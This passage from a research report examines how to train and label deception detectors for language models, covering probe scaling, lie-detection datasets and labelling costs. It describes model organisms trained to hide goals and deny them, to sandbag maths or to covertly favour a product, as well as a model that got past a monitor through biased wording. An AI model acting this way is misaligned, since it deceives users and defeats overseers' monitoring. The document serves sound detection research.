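The constants also vary too much for the team to look up a number for deception. To reach an error of 0.10 on the same 72B model, the all-layer probe needed these numbers of labels:

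| Dataset | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| General harm | 120 |
| Sycophancy | 780 |
| Prompt injection | 1,300 |
| Truth | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | 20,000 |
| Policy violation | 88,000 |

The halfway point also differs between model families. For truth judgement on a model with 8 billion parameters, it is about 140 labels in the Qwen3.5 family and 1,200 in Qwen2.5. Wu and Wei address this by fitting the laws on at least three smaller models from a family and extrapolating to the next size up. Their predictions for the floor were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72 percent of cases. This is useful to a company that trains probes for each new model, but it needs plenty of labels before it can fit the laws.

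The main results are also for base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. On the assistant versions of Qwen2.5, single-layer probes made fewer errors at every size, and the laws fitted to the base models overestimated the error by 0.084 on average. Chatbots may therefore need fewer labels than the formula suggests.

### Test data that resemble the training data

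In all of these results, the test examples come from the same dataset as the training examples. The truth test is the most demanding in this respect because it uses different relations from those in training. For example, a probe might have to judge who is married to whom after learning only from statements about other kinds of fact. But the sentences still come from the same database and have the same simple form. The jailbreak test uses new requests but wraps them in texts from the same set of 261 used in training.

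Wu and Wei report no test in which a probe is trained on one dataset and scored on another. They could have scored the truth probe on sycophancy, for instance, since the two datasets share their facts. The laws therefore describe how fast a probe learns the kind of example it was trained on, and they don't cover cases where the model lies in a way that the training data did not include.

None of the six datasets is labelled for deception. The truth statements have no speaker. The sycophancy dataset comes closer, because an assistant endorses a claim that it should recognise as false, but a script wrote the assistant's reply. A probe with an error of 0.05 on this data might be detecting whether the user is right rather than deception.

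### One set of labels for every model

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the use of many labelled examples directly on falsehoods told knowingly, and in situations unlike the training data. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own topic or format.

Whether a falsehood is a knowing one depends on what the model believes, so a label normally applies to only one model. The dataset includes only cases where the transcript itself contains the evidence, or where the fact is so well known that any competent model can be expected to know it. The label is then the same whichever model reads the transcript, which avoids relabelling everything for each new model.

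Nineteen of the families, with 76 percent of the transcripts, take examples from existing datasets and add a question at the end of each. An assistant gives an answer that is already marked truthful or deceptive, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies yes or no. As in the used-car example, the label depends on two things together, here the first answer and the reply, but a program can produce more than a hundred thousand such transcripts.

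Another 18 percent of the transcripts come from families built around lies that models generated themselves. Some models played games that reward deception, some were instructed or pressured to lie, and some continued a long conversation in which the assistant had already behaved disreputably. Hollinsworth and colleagues added text from other sources to these families so that a probe couldn't use signs of the model's own writing as a shortcut. The remaining 6 percent covers special cases such as very long transcripts and misreported tool results.

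They then balanced the collection so that exactly half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, no family has more than 8,000 transcripts, and neither length nor number of messages correlates with the label. They estimate that 0.74 percent of the labels are wrong.

FIBS is public, so our team could train a probe on it without using any of its 400 expert labels. The team would only need to run its own model over the transcripts to collect activations. But it should expect some mismatch, because nearly all of the text is off-policy for nearly every model, only 5.5 percent of the transcripts include any reasoning, and most of the situations are artificial.

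### More examples or more kinds of example

To measure the effect of volume, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on between 3,000 and 152,980 transcripts and scored them on recordings of AI agents, some of which had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. Performance was still improving at the largest size. These are the gains in AUROC from the last step, between 39,000 and 152,980 transcripts:

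| Probe | Qwen3.5 397B | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Small neural network | 0.006 | 0.175 | 0.005 |
| Covariance probe | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Small transformer | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.004 |

Nine of the 12 gains are clearly above zero, but most are small for nearly four times as much data. The small gains matter more than they seem to, because the scores were already high. The best result on this test was an AUROC of 0.987, and a rise from 0.980 to 0.987 would remove about a third of the remaining error. The large gain for the small neural network on Kimi K3 may be partly luck, since the researchers drew only one sample of 39,000 transcripts for that model.

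Volume and variety usually grow together. To separate their effects, the researchers ran an experiment, reported in the paper's appendix, that held the number of transcripts fixed and changed how many families they came from. They trained 640 probes on Qwen3.5 397B, using ten random orderings of the families. Of 108 comparisons between a smaller and a larger number of families, 16 showed a clear gain from having more, and one showed a slight loss. Chance would produce fewer gains, but nearly all of them occurred with 6,000 transcripts, and most of those were gains over a single family, typically of 0.02 to 0.05 in AUROC. With 15,000 transcripts, the number of families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015, and with 39,000 by at most 0.005. The results with 3,000 varied too much to show anything.

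The evidence from FIBS supports volume better than variety, perhaps because the families are less varied than they appear. Most of them end with a question about whether the assistant was truthful, and the researchers appended a similar question in the agent test. The families may differ mainly in topic and share the same task of comparing a short reply with what came before. Checkervarty found that concepts differ in how well one kind of example substitutes for another, and substitution may be easy for this task. Variety may still matter for strategic deception, where a bluff and a selective omission may have much less in common.

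### Denials of a hidden goal

A probe trained on FIBS could succeed by detecting that a reply contradicts the text before it, without using the model's beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore tested it on lies that the transcript does not reveal. They used eight model organisms based on Qwen3.6 27B, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, each trained to pursue a goal and deny having it. In one comparison, two of these models deny having the same goal, but only one has it. Their transcripts look alike once the reasoning is removed, but the small-transformer probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.995.

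In the main test, each model was asked about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that secretly assume the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately answers maths questions wrongly in English. For this last model, the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, so the model may not have believed it had the goal when asked in the main test.

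The eighth model makes the result more convincing because it shows that the probe was not just reacting to the wording of the denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to recommend a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, to users whose system prompt marks them as enterprise customers, and to behave normally with free users. It gives the same denial to both groups, which is a lie in the first case and arguably true in the second. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 for enterprise users and 0.75 for free users. With the threshold set to allow 2 percent false alarms, it flagged 94 percent of the denials to enterprise users and 2 percent of those to free users.

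The result has two caveats. The researchers kept only the clear cases: lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged, and honest denials that it hadn't. The probe also did no better than the very simple method of appending "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for the follow-up question and 0.908 for the probe. At a 2 percent false alarm rate, each caught only about 40 percent of the lies on the median model.

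### Detectors that failed on new kinds of lie

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) report much less encouraging results in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog. They suspected that earlier lie detectors had failed because the detectors learned from text the model hadn't written, so they collected about 200,000 examples, mostly of models' own statements, in 12 settings. They asked each model a question neutrally, then again under some pressure to answer differently, and counted a contradiction as a possible lie, subject to review by GPT-5.

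They then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to answer "Did you lie?" about their own transcripts. Each training run used about 5,000 examples covering half of the lie types. On these types, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets didn't help with new types, and most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples.

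Training detectors on one form of sycophancy helped them detect others, and training on cases where a model falsely denied being able to draw with text characters helped them detect deliberately poor chess. But training on factual lies didn't help with lies told while playing a role, and almost nothing helped with the broader category of deliberate underperformance. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did, which suggests that the detectors had learned surface features. This fits Natarajan and colleagues' finding that a probe chosen for a particular type of deception does better than the best general one.

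An apparent lie may not be deliberate, for three reasons. The model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, for example when a star next to an option makes it choose that option and it then invents a reason. Some apparent lies may be reflexes with no intention behind them. A role or system prompt may also change what the model believes. An answer that contradicts what it says in other contexts would then not be a lie, and the detector would learn to spot a change of context. In all three cases, a detector could still score well on familiar settings by recognising the setting.

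### Why the two studies might disagree

Both studies found that adding more kinds of training data made little difference when the amount of data was fixed or modest, and that deliberate underperformance was unusually hard to detect. Their results conflict on how well a detector works in situations it wasn't trained on.

| | Probes trained on FIBS | Fine-tuned Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | The probe only | The language model, through a small set of added weights |
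| Training examples | 152,980 | About 5,000 per run |
| Source of the lies | Mostly text from elsewhere | Mostly the models' own answers |
| Evidence of a lie | The transcript, or a well-known fact | A different answer when asked neutrally |
| New situations tested | Agents with secret tasks, hidden goals, political falsehoods | The half of the lie types left out of training |
| AUROC in new situations | Above 0.9 in most tests on larger models | 0.70 to 0.75 |

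The training data look like the most important difference. In several of Hopkins and colleagues' settings, the deceptive transcript contains something that the honest one lacks. For example, the chess model that plays badly is told it will be shut down if its rating gets too high, while the honest one is told only that it is a strong player. A detector can score well on this setting by recognising the threat, but that doesn't help it detect sycophancy. In most of FIBS, the same first answer can precede an honest or a dishonest reply, so a detector can't infer the label from the circumstances that led to that answer.

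The scoring method may widen the gap. For each transcript, Hollinsworth and colleagues usually took the difference between the probe's scores with "yes" and with "no" as the last reply. This turns every test transcript into a matched pair and cancels anything that doesn't depend on the reply, such as an unusual topic. The final question in their new situations also resembled those in training, which made the situations less new.

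Fine-tuning could also matter, because it can alter the model so that it recognises each setting, while a probe can only use what the activations already contain. Hopkins and colleagues say that methods based on internal representations may do better. But fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, since von Klinski and colleagues found that probes on unaltered models also failed when the circumstances of the lie changed.

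The models differ as well. Without fine-tuning, Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.80 at recognising its own lies, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question. Qwen3 235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. The FIBS probes also did far worse on the smallest model in each family. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in how well the models represent their own honesty, whatever detector is used.

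The number of examples is a less likely cause of the low scores. If 400 examples gave the Gemma detectors most of the improvement they would ever get, another 150,000 of the same sort probably wouldn't have helped much. Random labelling errors are also an unlikely cause. When a share e of the labels in a balanced test is flipped at random, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only 1 − e. For random errors alone to lower a perfect detector's AUROC to 0.72, 28 percent of the labels would have to be wrong, and with that many random errors no detector could have reached 0.95 on the familiar types. Systematic errors could explain the low scores, because a detector can learn to reproduce them within one type of lie and then fail on the next. GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of the original labels, so some systematic errors could easily remain.

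### An experiment that could settle it

Both groups have released their data, so a third group could train each kind of detector on each collection without paying for new expert labels. It would do this for one weaker and one stronger model, such as Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 397B. It would train every detector on the same number of examples, perhaps 5,000, and run the same tests on all of them, including tests on types of lie absent from their training. The group could then repeat the training with 400 and 20,000 examples to see whether the amount of data changes the result.

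The most informative single comparison is to train a probe on unaltered activations from half of Hopkins and colleagues' lie types and test it on the other half. If its AUROC is around 0.9, fine-tuning was the main problem. If it stays near 0.72, and a probe trained on the same number of FIBS transcripts does much better on the same test, the training data were the main problem. If both probes stay near 0.72, the held-out lies are probably harder or less clearly lies than the ones in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, and choosing different training examples from these two collections won't help much.

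The group should score every detector with and without subtracting "yes" and "no" replies, since the subtraction alone could account for much of the difference. It should also make one version of the training set without any transcripts that end with a question about honesty. If the FIBS probes trained on that version fail on the hidden-goal models, their success depended more on training with that question than on the amount of data.

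## How far the labels can be trusted, and what they cost

A team that labels transcripts with a language model can collect 150,000 labels and still have too few correct ones. When the model's errors are rare or random, a large collection makes up for them and careful selection matters less. Adding more labels doesn't help if many are wrong in the same way, and 400 expert labels will contain the same error if the experts share the misconception. A team therefore has to know what kind of errors its labels contain before it decides which transcripts to label.

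### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to research on deception detectors is a lack of examples that anyone can confidently label. They describe three ways a reply can look deceptive without being strategic deception.

A reply that looks deceptive may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden when its owner lets it out. The dog may understand what its owner will believe, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. The same doubt applies to a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned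 to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It could have been planning to conceal something, or it could just have formed a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues guess that it was habit, because the training task was so narrow.

The model may also be playing a part. MASK, a benchmark that measures how readily models lie, has a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. The president asks whether the documents there are secure after a possible breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But the reply also described the agent's ramrod posture and steady voice, as a short story would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the author of such a prompt probably had, it very often named AI research or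 engineering, and it seldom did so for prompts from real users. (They add that a model may not consider how realistic a scenario is until somebody asks.)

Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. The researchers told Gemini in its system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini kept to this identity unless they questioned it at length with convincing evidence or used prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When the system prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini dropped the identity once it was told it could stop role-playing. Someone who knows which model is running would label "I am Qwen" a lie in both cases, but in the first case that label may well be wrong.

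We can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we have a fair idea of what it wants. Smith and colleagues point out that with a language model we have to guess the goals as well as the beliefs, and that in plain conversation the model's only actions are more statements. Their cases show that labels can be wrong for reasons an expert might not notice, but not how often this happens.

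### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues considered five workarounds, and concluded that each is useful but that none is enough.

A team can label whether a model knowingly says something false and ignore its purpose in saying it. Examples are then easier to find, but the label still depends on what the model believes, and role-play is still hard to label. If a model knows that it is writing fiction, it is unclear whether even a character's true statements count as honest.

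A team can also label examples using the model's written reasoning. When the reasoning states an intention to mislead, the label is almost certainly right. But the team will label as honest any deception that the reasoning doesn't mention. A detector that only recognises talk of deceiving would then get a perfect score, and the test wouldn't show whether it can also catch unstated deception.

Researchers who train a model organism to hold a chosen belief, so that they know the answer in advance, still have to check whether the belief took hold. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, which may not match what it believes, and the check relies on the same methods as for any other model. Studying agents at real work has the advantage that their actions can contradict their words. But it also allows more rival explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings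 at all.

The last option is to train a detector on simple deception and hope that it generalises to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but object that nobody could confirm this without trustworthy examples of strategic deception.

Of the five, switching to knowing falsehoods has worked best so far. Hollinsworth and colleagues relied almost entirely on falsehoods that can be identified from the transcript itself, which gave them an estimated error rate below 1 percent. The drawback is that their labels don't distinguish scheming from slipping into playing a character.

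### Checking a belief before labelling a lie

When the transcript doesn't show what the model believes, researchers usually compare its answers with and without a reason to lie. Hopkins and colleagues did this with neutral and pressured questions. They also challenged the model with a question such as "Are you sure?" to see whether it stuck to the answer it gave under pressure.

A single neutral answer is weak evidence of a belief. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 70 percent of the time, whatever the pressure. One neutral answer and one pressured answer will conflict 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent of the time by chance. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only multiple-choice questions that the model answered the same way ten times out of ten. A model that gives its most common answer 70 percent of the time would pass that filter on about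 3 percent of questions. The researchers then added a hint pointing to another answer to the remaining questions, and collected both replies that followed the hint and replies that didn't.

Ten identical answers establish only what the model believes when it is not under pressure. Cooney and colleagues argue that a model must know it is lying in the context where it lies, and they criticise earlier work for accepting a contrary belief held in any context. They advise researchers to test a doubtful belief in several settings and to avoid prompts that supply part of the answer, since these could create the belief they are meant to reveal.

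They also point out that labeling lies is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says means detecting a lie. Researchers can therefore collect only lies that some method already detects, and these may be easier to catch than the rest.

### Model organisms that may not have been lying

Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One family imitates a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Its makers say that these models probably don't think of themselves as underperforming. If so, a lie detector is right not to flag such a model when it denies underperforming.

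The best-supported public example was a model with a secret assumption about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues tested it on new requests where the user's gender matters but isn't stated, such as translations into a language with gendered endings. The version that should have assumed the user was a woman assumed a man 23 percent of the time.

The choice of base model may be part of the problem. Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about its own behaviour even without such training. The researchers asked the ordinary Llama model 40 questions about each of four hidden behaviours it had never learned. For each behaviour, seven or eight of its answers were false confessions, compared with at most one for each of two Qwen models.

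Cooney and colleagues therefore built their own. They wrote system prompts for seven kinds of hidden behaviour, each telling the model to reason openly about the behaviour and deny it in the reply. They collected the model's answers to about 2,000 questions for each behaviour, had another model tidy them, and trained on the answers with the system prompt removed. They did this with two Qwen models and dropped one combination of model and behaviour because it didn't produce consistent lies, which left 13 organisms.

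To verify the beliefs, the researchers discarded every reply without a clear sign of the belief in the model's reasoning. This check is not conclusive, because the training data included that reasoning and the model may be reciting it. They also ran more convincing tests on unfamiliar tasks. The organisms with a gender secret acted on the right gender in 60 percent of cases on the older Qwen model and 78 percent on the newer one. A perfect score was unlikely, since many of these tasks can be done well without using the secret. The organisms that deliberately fail at maths reasoned about doing so on 94 percent of new maths questions, including a hedge-fund interview puzzle that disguised the maths in words.

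Three lie detectors that use activations or answer probabilities did badly on these organisms. Their median balanced accuracies were between 0.50 and 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on lies told on instruction. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an obvious advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that show up in the reasoning. The other three detectors' low scores are more informative than earlier failures because the labels are less likely to be the cause.

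### The maths sandbagger

Hollinsworth and colleagues came to doubt a label after their probe reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on the model organism that sandbags (deliberately underperforms) at maths in English.

The researchers first tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It reached 0.80, its lowest result on the eight organisms tested. With a false alarm rate of 2 percent, it caught 6 percent of this organism's lies, compared with 13 to 99 percent for the other seven. When the researchers placed a maths question and the organism's own wrong answer earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. They also noticed that this organism tends to reason "I am trained to underperform", while the others reason along the lines of "I know the user is male", and they suggest that this wording may confuse the probe.

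They conclude that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the hidden goal when somebody asks about it with no lead-up. That's plausible, but the evidence is mixed. The oracle reads activations from many more layers and tokens than the probe does, but they come from the same model processing the same text, so the oracle could miss some of the same things. The oracle's score of 0.80 is also still well above chance. The inserted wrong answer puts evidence of the lie into the transcript, and the probe had learned to detect contradictions of that kind, so its score could have risen without any change in what the model believed. The model's reasoning had also mentioned the goal in every transcript used in the original test.

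If a team throws out labels whenever its detector disagrees with them, the detector can't fail the test. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded well against this by keeping the low score in their results and running both checks on all eight organisms, including those where the probe did well. A stricter safeguard would be to write down, before scoring the detector, what evidence would overturn a label.

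### How often labels change on review

Hopkins and colleagues first labelled their examples automatically, using signals such as a fall in performance under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed these labels and changed about 25 percent of them overall, and 46 percent for self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently because it appears to be its own. Much of the problem arose because a user's opinion sometimes made a model switch answers at random, towards the opinion or away from it, and the automatic rule counted every switch towards it as sycophancy.

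A changed label isn't always a corrected one. To choose a judge, the researchers compared five language models with one human annotator on 65 examples. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator most often:

| Kind of example | Number | GPT-5 agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10 | 100% |
| Sandbagging | 10 | 90% |
| Text from existing datasets | 10 | 90% |
| Factual lies | 10 | 80% |
| Tool use | 5 | 80% |
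| Unfaithful explanations | 10 | 70% |
| Games | 10 | 60% |

In total, the annotator agreed with the judges on 53 of 65 examples, or 82 percent. With so few examples, the true rate could be from about 70 to 89 percent. Agreement on games was close to the 50 percent expected by chance, yet each of the five judges matched their majority verdict on games at least 95 percent of the time. Either the judges shared a misconception or the annotator had one, and we can't tell which with only one annotator.

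The judge's instructions may have contributed, because they ruled out inferring intent but defined an omission as "deliberately" leaving out important information. Smith and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they used a language model to look for lies in MASK transcripts. Its labels had low agreement with the official ones. In one transcript, a church assistant admits that the staff know about rodents, then invents reassuring details about where the animals are. MASK labels this honest because it checks only whether the staff know. The language model labeled it a lie, and both labels were correct under the instructions that produced them.

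Labelling errors can also be more common in one class than the other. In a dataset called Harm Pressure, a model counts as lying if it gives a wrong answer to a dangerous question that it can otherwise answer correctly. Cooney and colleagues checked the answer key using a model that doesn't refuse such questions. It disagreed with the key on 13 percent of the examples labelled honest and 34 percent of those labelled lies. The checking model may be wrong in some of these cases, but a probe trained on this dataset could partly learn to detect which questions have a wrong answer in the key.

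### Random errors and systematic ones

Suppose half of the transcripts are deceptive, and that each label is wrong with probability r, independently of everything else. Let μ_D and μ_H be the average values of some activation for deceptive and honest transcripts. The group labelled deceptive is a mixture, with an average of (1 − r)μ_D + rμ_H, and the group labelled honest has an average of (1 − r)μ_H + rμ_D. The difference between the two groups is therefore

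(1 − 2r)(μ_D − μ_H)

The errors multiply the signal by 1 − 2r but leave the noise about the same. The noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the team needs about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many labels for the same precision.

| Share of labels flipped | Labels needed, compared with none flipped | What 400 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times | 324 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 256 |
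| 25% | 4 times | 100 |
| 46% | 156 times | 3 |

(The revision rates in Hopkins and colleagues' study aren't quite values of r, because the revised labels can be wrong too.)

Random errors are a weak reason to avoid machine labelling. By this formula, 5,000 machine labels are more useful than 400 perfect expert labels as long as fewer than about 36 percent of the machine labels are wrong.

The formula assumes balanced classes, and the same error rate is far more harmful when deception is rare. If a machine labels our whole pool of 100,000 transcripts and flips 5 percent of the labels at random, it correctly marks 475 of the 500 deceptive transcripts but also marks 4,975 honest ones as deceptive, so more than nine in ten of its positive labels are wrong.

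Systematic labelling errors don't average out as more labels are added. Suppose a fifth of the honest transcripts are role-play, and the labelling instructions lead every annotator to mark role-play as deceptive. The probe that best fits these labels will flag role-play, and increasing the labels from 400 to 400,000 will only make it learn this mistake more precisely. If the test labels follow the same instructions, the probe may look perfect while wrongly flagging 20 percent of honest transcripts.

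The same thing happens when a team estimates what share of a balanced collection is deceptive. Suppose its labeling instructions raise the estimate by 10 percentage points. With 400 labels, the random error is about 2.5 points and the typical total error is √(10² + 2.5²) = 10.3 points. With 40,000 labels, the random error drops to 0.25 points, but the total error is still 10.0 points. Only better instructions or a better belief check would reduce it further.

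### A second opinion or a new transcript

With a fixed budget, the team can have an expert label a new transcript or have another expert label an old one. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) found that repeated labelling can improve a classifier when labels are noisy, though not always, and that it is more likely to be worthwhile when obtaining the examples also costs money.

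Suppose experts err independently, each with an error rate r of 25 percent. If three experts label the same transcript and the majority decides, the error rate falls to 3r² − 2r³, or 15.6 percent. By the formula above, one opinion on each of 400 transcripts is worth 100 correct labels, while three opinions on each of 133 transcripts are worth about 63, so it is better to label new transcripts if they are free.

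Transcripts often aren't free, because somebody may have to write the scenario and question the model about its beliefs before an expert sees the result. If this preparation costs more than about 1.2 expert opinions per transcript, getting three opinions on each transcript becomes the better use of the money. Calling in the third expert only when the first two disagree lowers the break-even point to about half the cost of an opinion. If experts are wrong only 5 percent of the time, three opinions are worthwhile only when preparation costs at least about nine times as much as one opinion.

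Some double labelling is useful in any case, because it lets the team estimate r, each expert's error rate. Two experts with independent errors disagree on a share 2r(1 − r) of the transcripts, so 9.5 percent disagreement implies an error rate of 5 percent, and 37.5 percent implies 25 percent. High agreement is much weaker evidence of accurate labels than low agreement is of errors, because experts who share a mistaken view of role-play will agree with each other and the estimate will be too low.

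### Counting the expert's time

Selection rules usually assume that every label takes the same amount of time. But an expert may need five minutes to label a transcript of a short chat and fifty to label the log of an agent's work over an afternoon. If the chat would provide 0.3 bits of information and the log 0.9, a rule that ranks by information picks the log. A rule that ranks by information per hour picks the chat, which provides 3.6 bits per hour compared with 1.1 for the log. The length of a transcript gives a rough estimate of labeling time in advance.

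The calculation should also account for the expert's reliability. Suppose a probe gives a transcript a probability of 0.5, and the transcript is so ambiguous that the expert is wrong a quarter of the time. The expert's label then provides only 0.19 bits of information about the correct answer. The label would provide 0.30 bits for a transcript that the probe already puts at 0.9 and the expert judges correctly 95 percent of the time. Uncertainty sampling would choose the ambiguous transcript, which probably also takes longer to read.

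At 6 minutes each, 400 labels take 40 hours, and at 30 minutes each they take 200. These timings are invented, but the real ones would greatly affect the budget. Hopkins and colleagues report how often their annotator and judges agreed, but not how long the annotator took or what the work cost. A team would benefit from timing its own expert on a few dozen transcripts of different kinds before setting a budget.

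Setting up the selection takes time too. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language processing, 63 of whom had used active learning. Users most often mentioned hard annotation cases as an obstacle, followed by coordinating several annotators. Respondents described 33 recent projects with human annotators, and uncertainty sampling was the most common selection rule. They considered 91 percent of these projects successful, but thought active learning had been effective in only 67 percent. Where it had disappointed, they most often blamed unsuitable tools and the effort of set-up. In a similar 2009 survey, only 20 percent of respondents had used active learning to support annotation, and complaints about tools, set-up and uncertain savings were already common.

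The survey wasn't about deception, and its sample probably over-represents enthusiasts, since the researchers wrote to 601 people who had published papers on active learning. Still, the complaint about set-up is especially relevant to a project with 400 labels. If the selection system takes a week to build, it has to save a week of work on a few hundred labels, while a week adds little to the work of labelling 50,000 examples. Respondents' reports that active learning was effective are opinions rather than measurements, because few projects label a second, random sample for comparison.

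### Machine labels with an expert check

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a way to combine machine and expert labels that limits the share of wrong ones. The team picks a tolerable error rate ε and a small probability α of exceeding it. A machine labels every example and gives each label an uncertainty score. An expert then checks a random sample, which the team uses to estimate the share of labels that would be wrong if it kept every machine label below a given uncertainty. The team sets the threshold where the upper confidence limit of that estimate reaches ε, and the expert labels everything above it.

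Suppose the team has 2,000 candidate transcripts and sets both ε and α at 5 percent. The expert checks 200 at random. In 4 of them, the machine's label is wrong even though it is among the 90 percent of labels the machine was most certain about. The estimated error is 2 percent, with an upper limit of about 3.6 percent. The team can therefore keep the machine's 1,800 most certain labels and have the expert label the other 200 transcripts, which brings the expert's total to the maximum of 400.

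The guarantee holds however poor the uncertainty scores are, but poor scores mean more work for the expert. If the scores show low uncertainty for one kind of transcript that the machine labels wrongly and high uncertainty for another that it labels correctly, the expert will mostly be confirming labels that were already right. Candès and colleagues suggest correcting the scores separately for each kind of transcript, using a small sample of expert labels. They also describe a version that chooses among several machine labellers and accounts for the price of each.

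The guarantee covers the share of errors in the whole collection. In our pool, a machine that labels every transcript honest is wrong only 0.5 percent of the time, so it would meet almost any tolerance while finding no deception. The team should therefore apply the method to a narrower set of candidates in which deception is common. The method also treats the expert's label as the truth. If the expert mistakes role-play for deception, the procedure will reproduce that mistake, and the resulting labels will still satisfy the guarantee.

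### Evidence that would decide the question

Several experts could independently label the same few hundred transcripts, using one written definition, and record how long each takes. The set should include role-play, jokes and misleading truths as well as plain lies. A month later, the experts would relabel some transcripts without seeing their earlier answers. If experts contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another, most of the errors are random and more labels will fix them. If they are consistent over time but disagree with their colleagues, the problem is the definition or the evidence, and more labels won't help.

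The next step would be to train one probe on 400 labels that have passed a thorough belief check and another on 5,000 machine labels for the same kinds of transcript. Researchers would test both on cases where an agent's actions reveal what it believed. If the second probe does better, the field needs more labels. If it still fails on the kinds of transcript where the machine and the experts disagree, even after training on 50,000 machine labels, the labels need to be more accurate.

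Smith and colleagues suggest a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally good players compete in a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets a lie detector. Without it, each should win half the time, so any lasting advantage shows that the detector provides useful information. But in a game like Werewolf, where a few players must hide a secret role, the detector could succeed by detecting the role instead of the lie. Trying the same detector on several games would help rule that out.

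## How selective labelling distorts what is learned

Even correct labels can mislead if the labelled transcripts are unusual. Most selection rules favour unusual transcripts by design, so the labelled set soon stops resembling the pool it was drawn from. The resulting sampling bias is hard to notice because a classifier can fit every label and still be wrong about a large group of unlabelled transcripts.

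### A missed cluster

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, describe a pool on which uncertainty sampling goes wrong and never recovers. Its inputs lie along a line in four groups. Suppose the line is a score for how deceptive a transcript looks, and the groups, from lowest score to highest, are these:

| Group | Share | Correct label | Learner's cutoff | Best cutoff |
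|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain honest answers | 45% | Honest | Right | Right |
| Quiet omissions | 5% | Deceptive | All wrong | Right |
| Exaggerations | 5% | Lower half honest, upper half deceptive | Right | Half wrong |
| Blatant lies | 45% | Deceptive | Right | Right |
| Total error | | | 5% | 2.5% |

The omissions score low because the model says nothing false. If the team starts with ten random labels, there is a 60 percent chance that none of them is an omission. In that case, the first cutoff falls among the exaggerations, which score between the honest answers and the blatant lies, and so does every transcript the expert labels afterwards. The cutoff settles exactly where exaggerations become deceptive, and all the omissions count as honest. A cutoff just below the omissions would halve the error, but the learner won't find it even with 400,000 labels.

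The team gets no warning, because the learner's cutoff classifies every labelled transcript correctly. The damage would be even harder to see in our pool of 100,000. Suppose 400 of the 500 deceptive transcripts are blatant lies and 100 are quiet omissions. A probe that catches every lie but no omissions misclassifies only 0.1 percent of the pool, yet it misses a fifth of the deception. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse in many dimensions, where the learner can more easily overlook a group.

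Dasgupta's survey points out that later versions of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's cautious learner, designed for imperfect data, avoid this problem because the cutoffs they haven't ruled out lie on both sides of the omissions. But as we saw, that learner isn't practical for a probe with 3,584 weights, so the team needs another remedy.

### Labelling by cluster and at random

Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy is to group similar transcripts before anyone labels them. A program builds a tree in which small clusters join into larger ones until one cluster contains the whole pool. The expert labels a few random members of this top cluster. If the labels are mixed, the program splits the cluster and continues with its branches. If they are nearly all the same, it samples that cluster less. When the labelling budget runs out, the program gives every transcript the majority label of its cluster, and the team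 can train a probe on the labelled pool.

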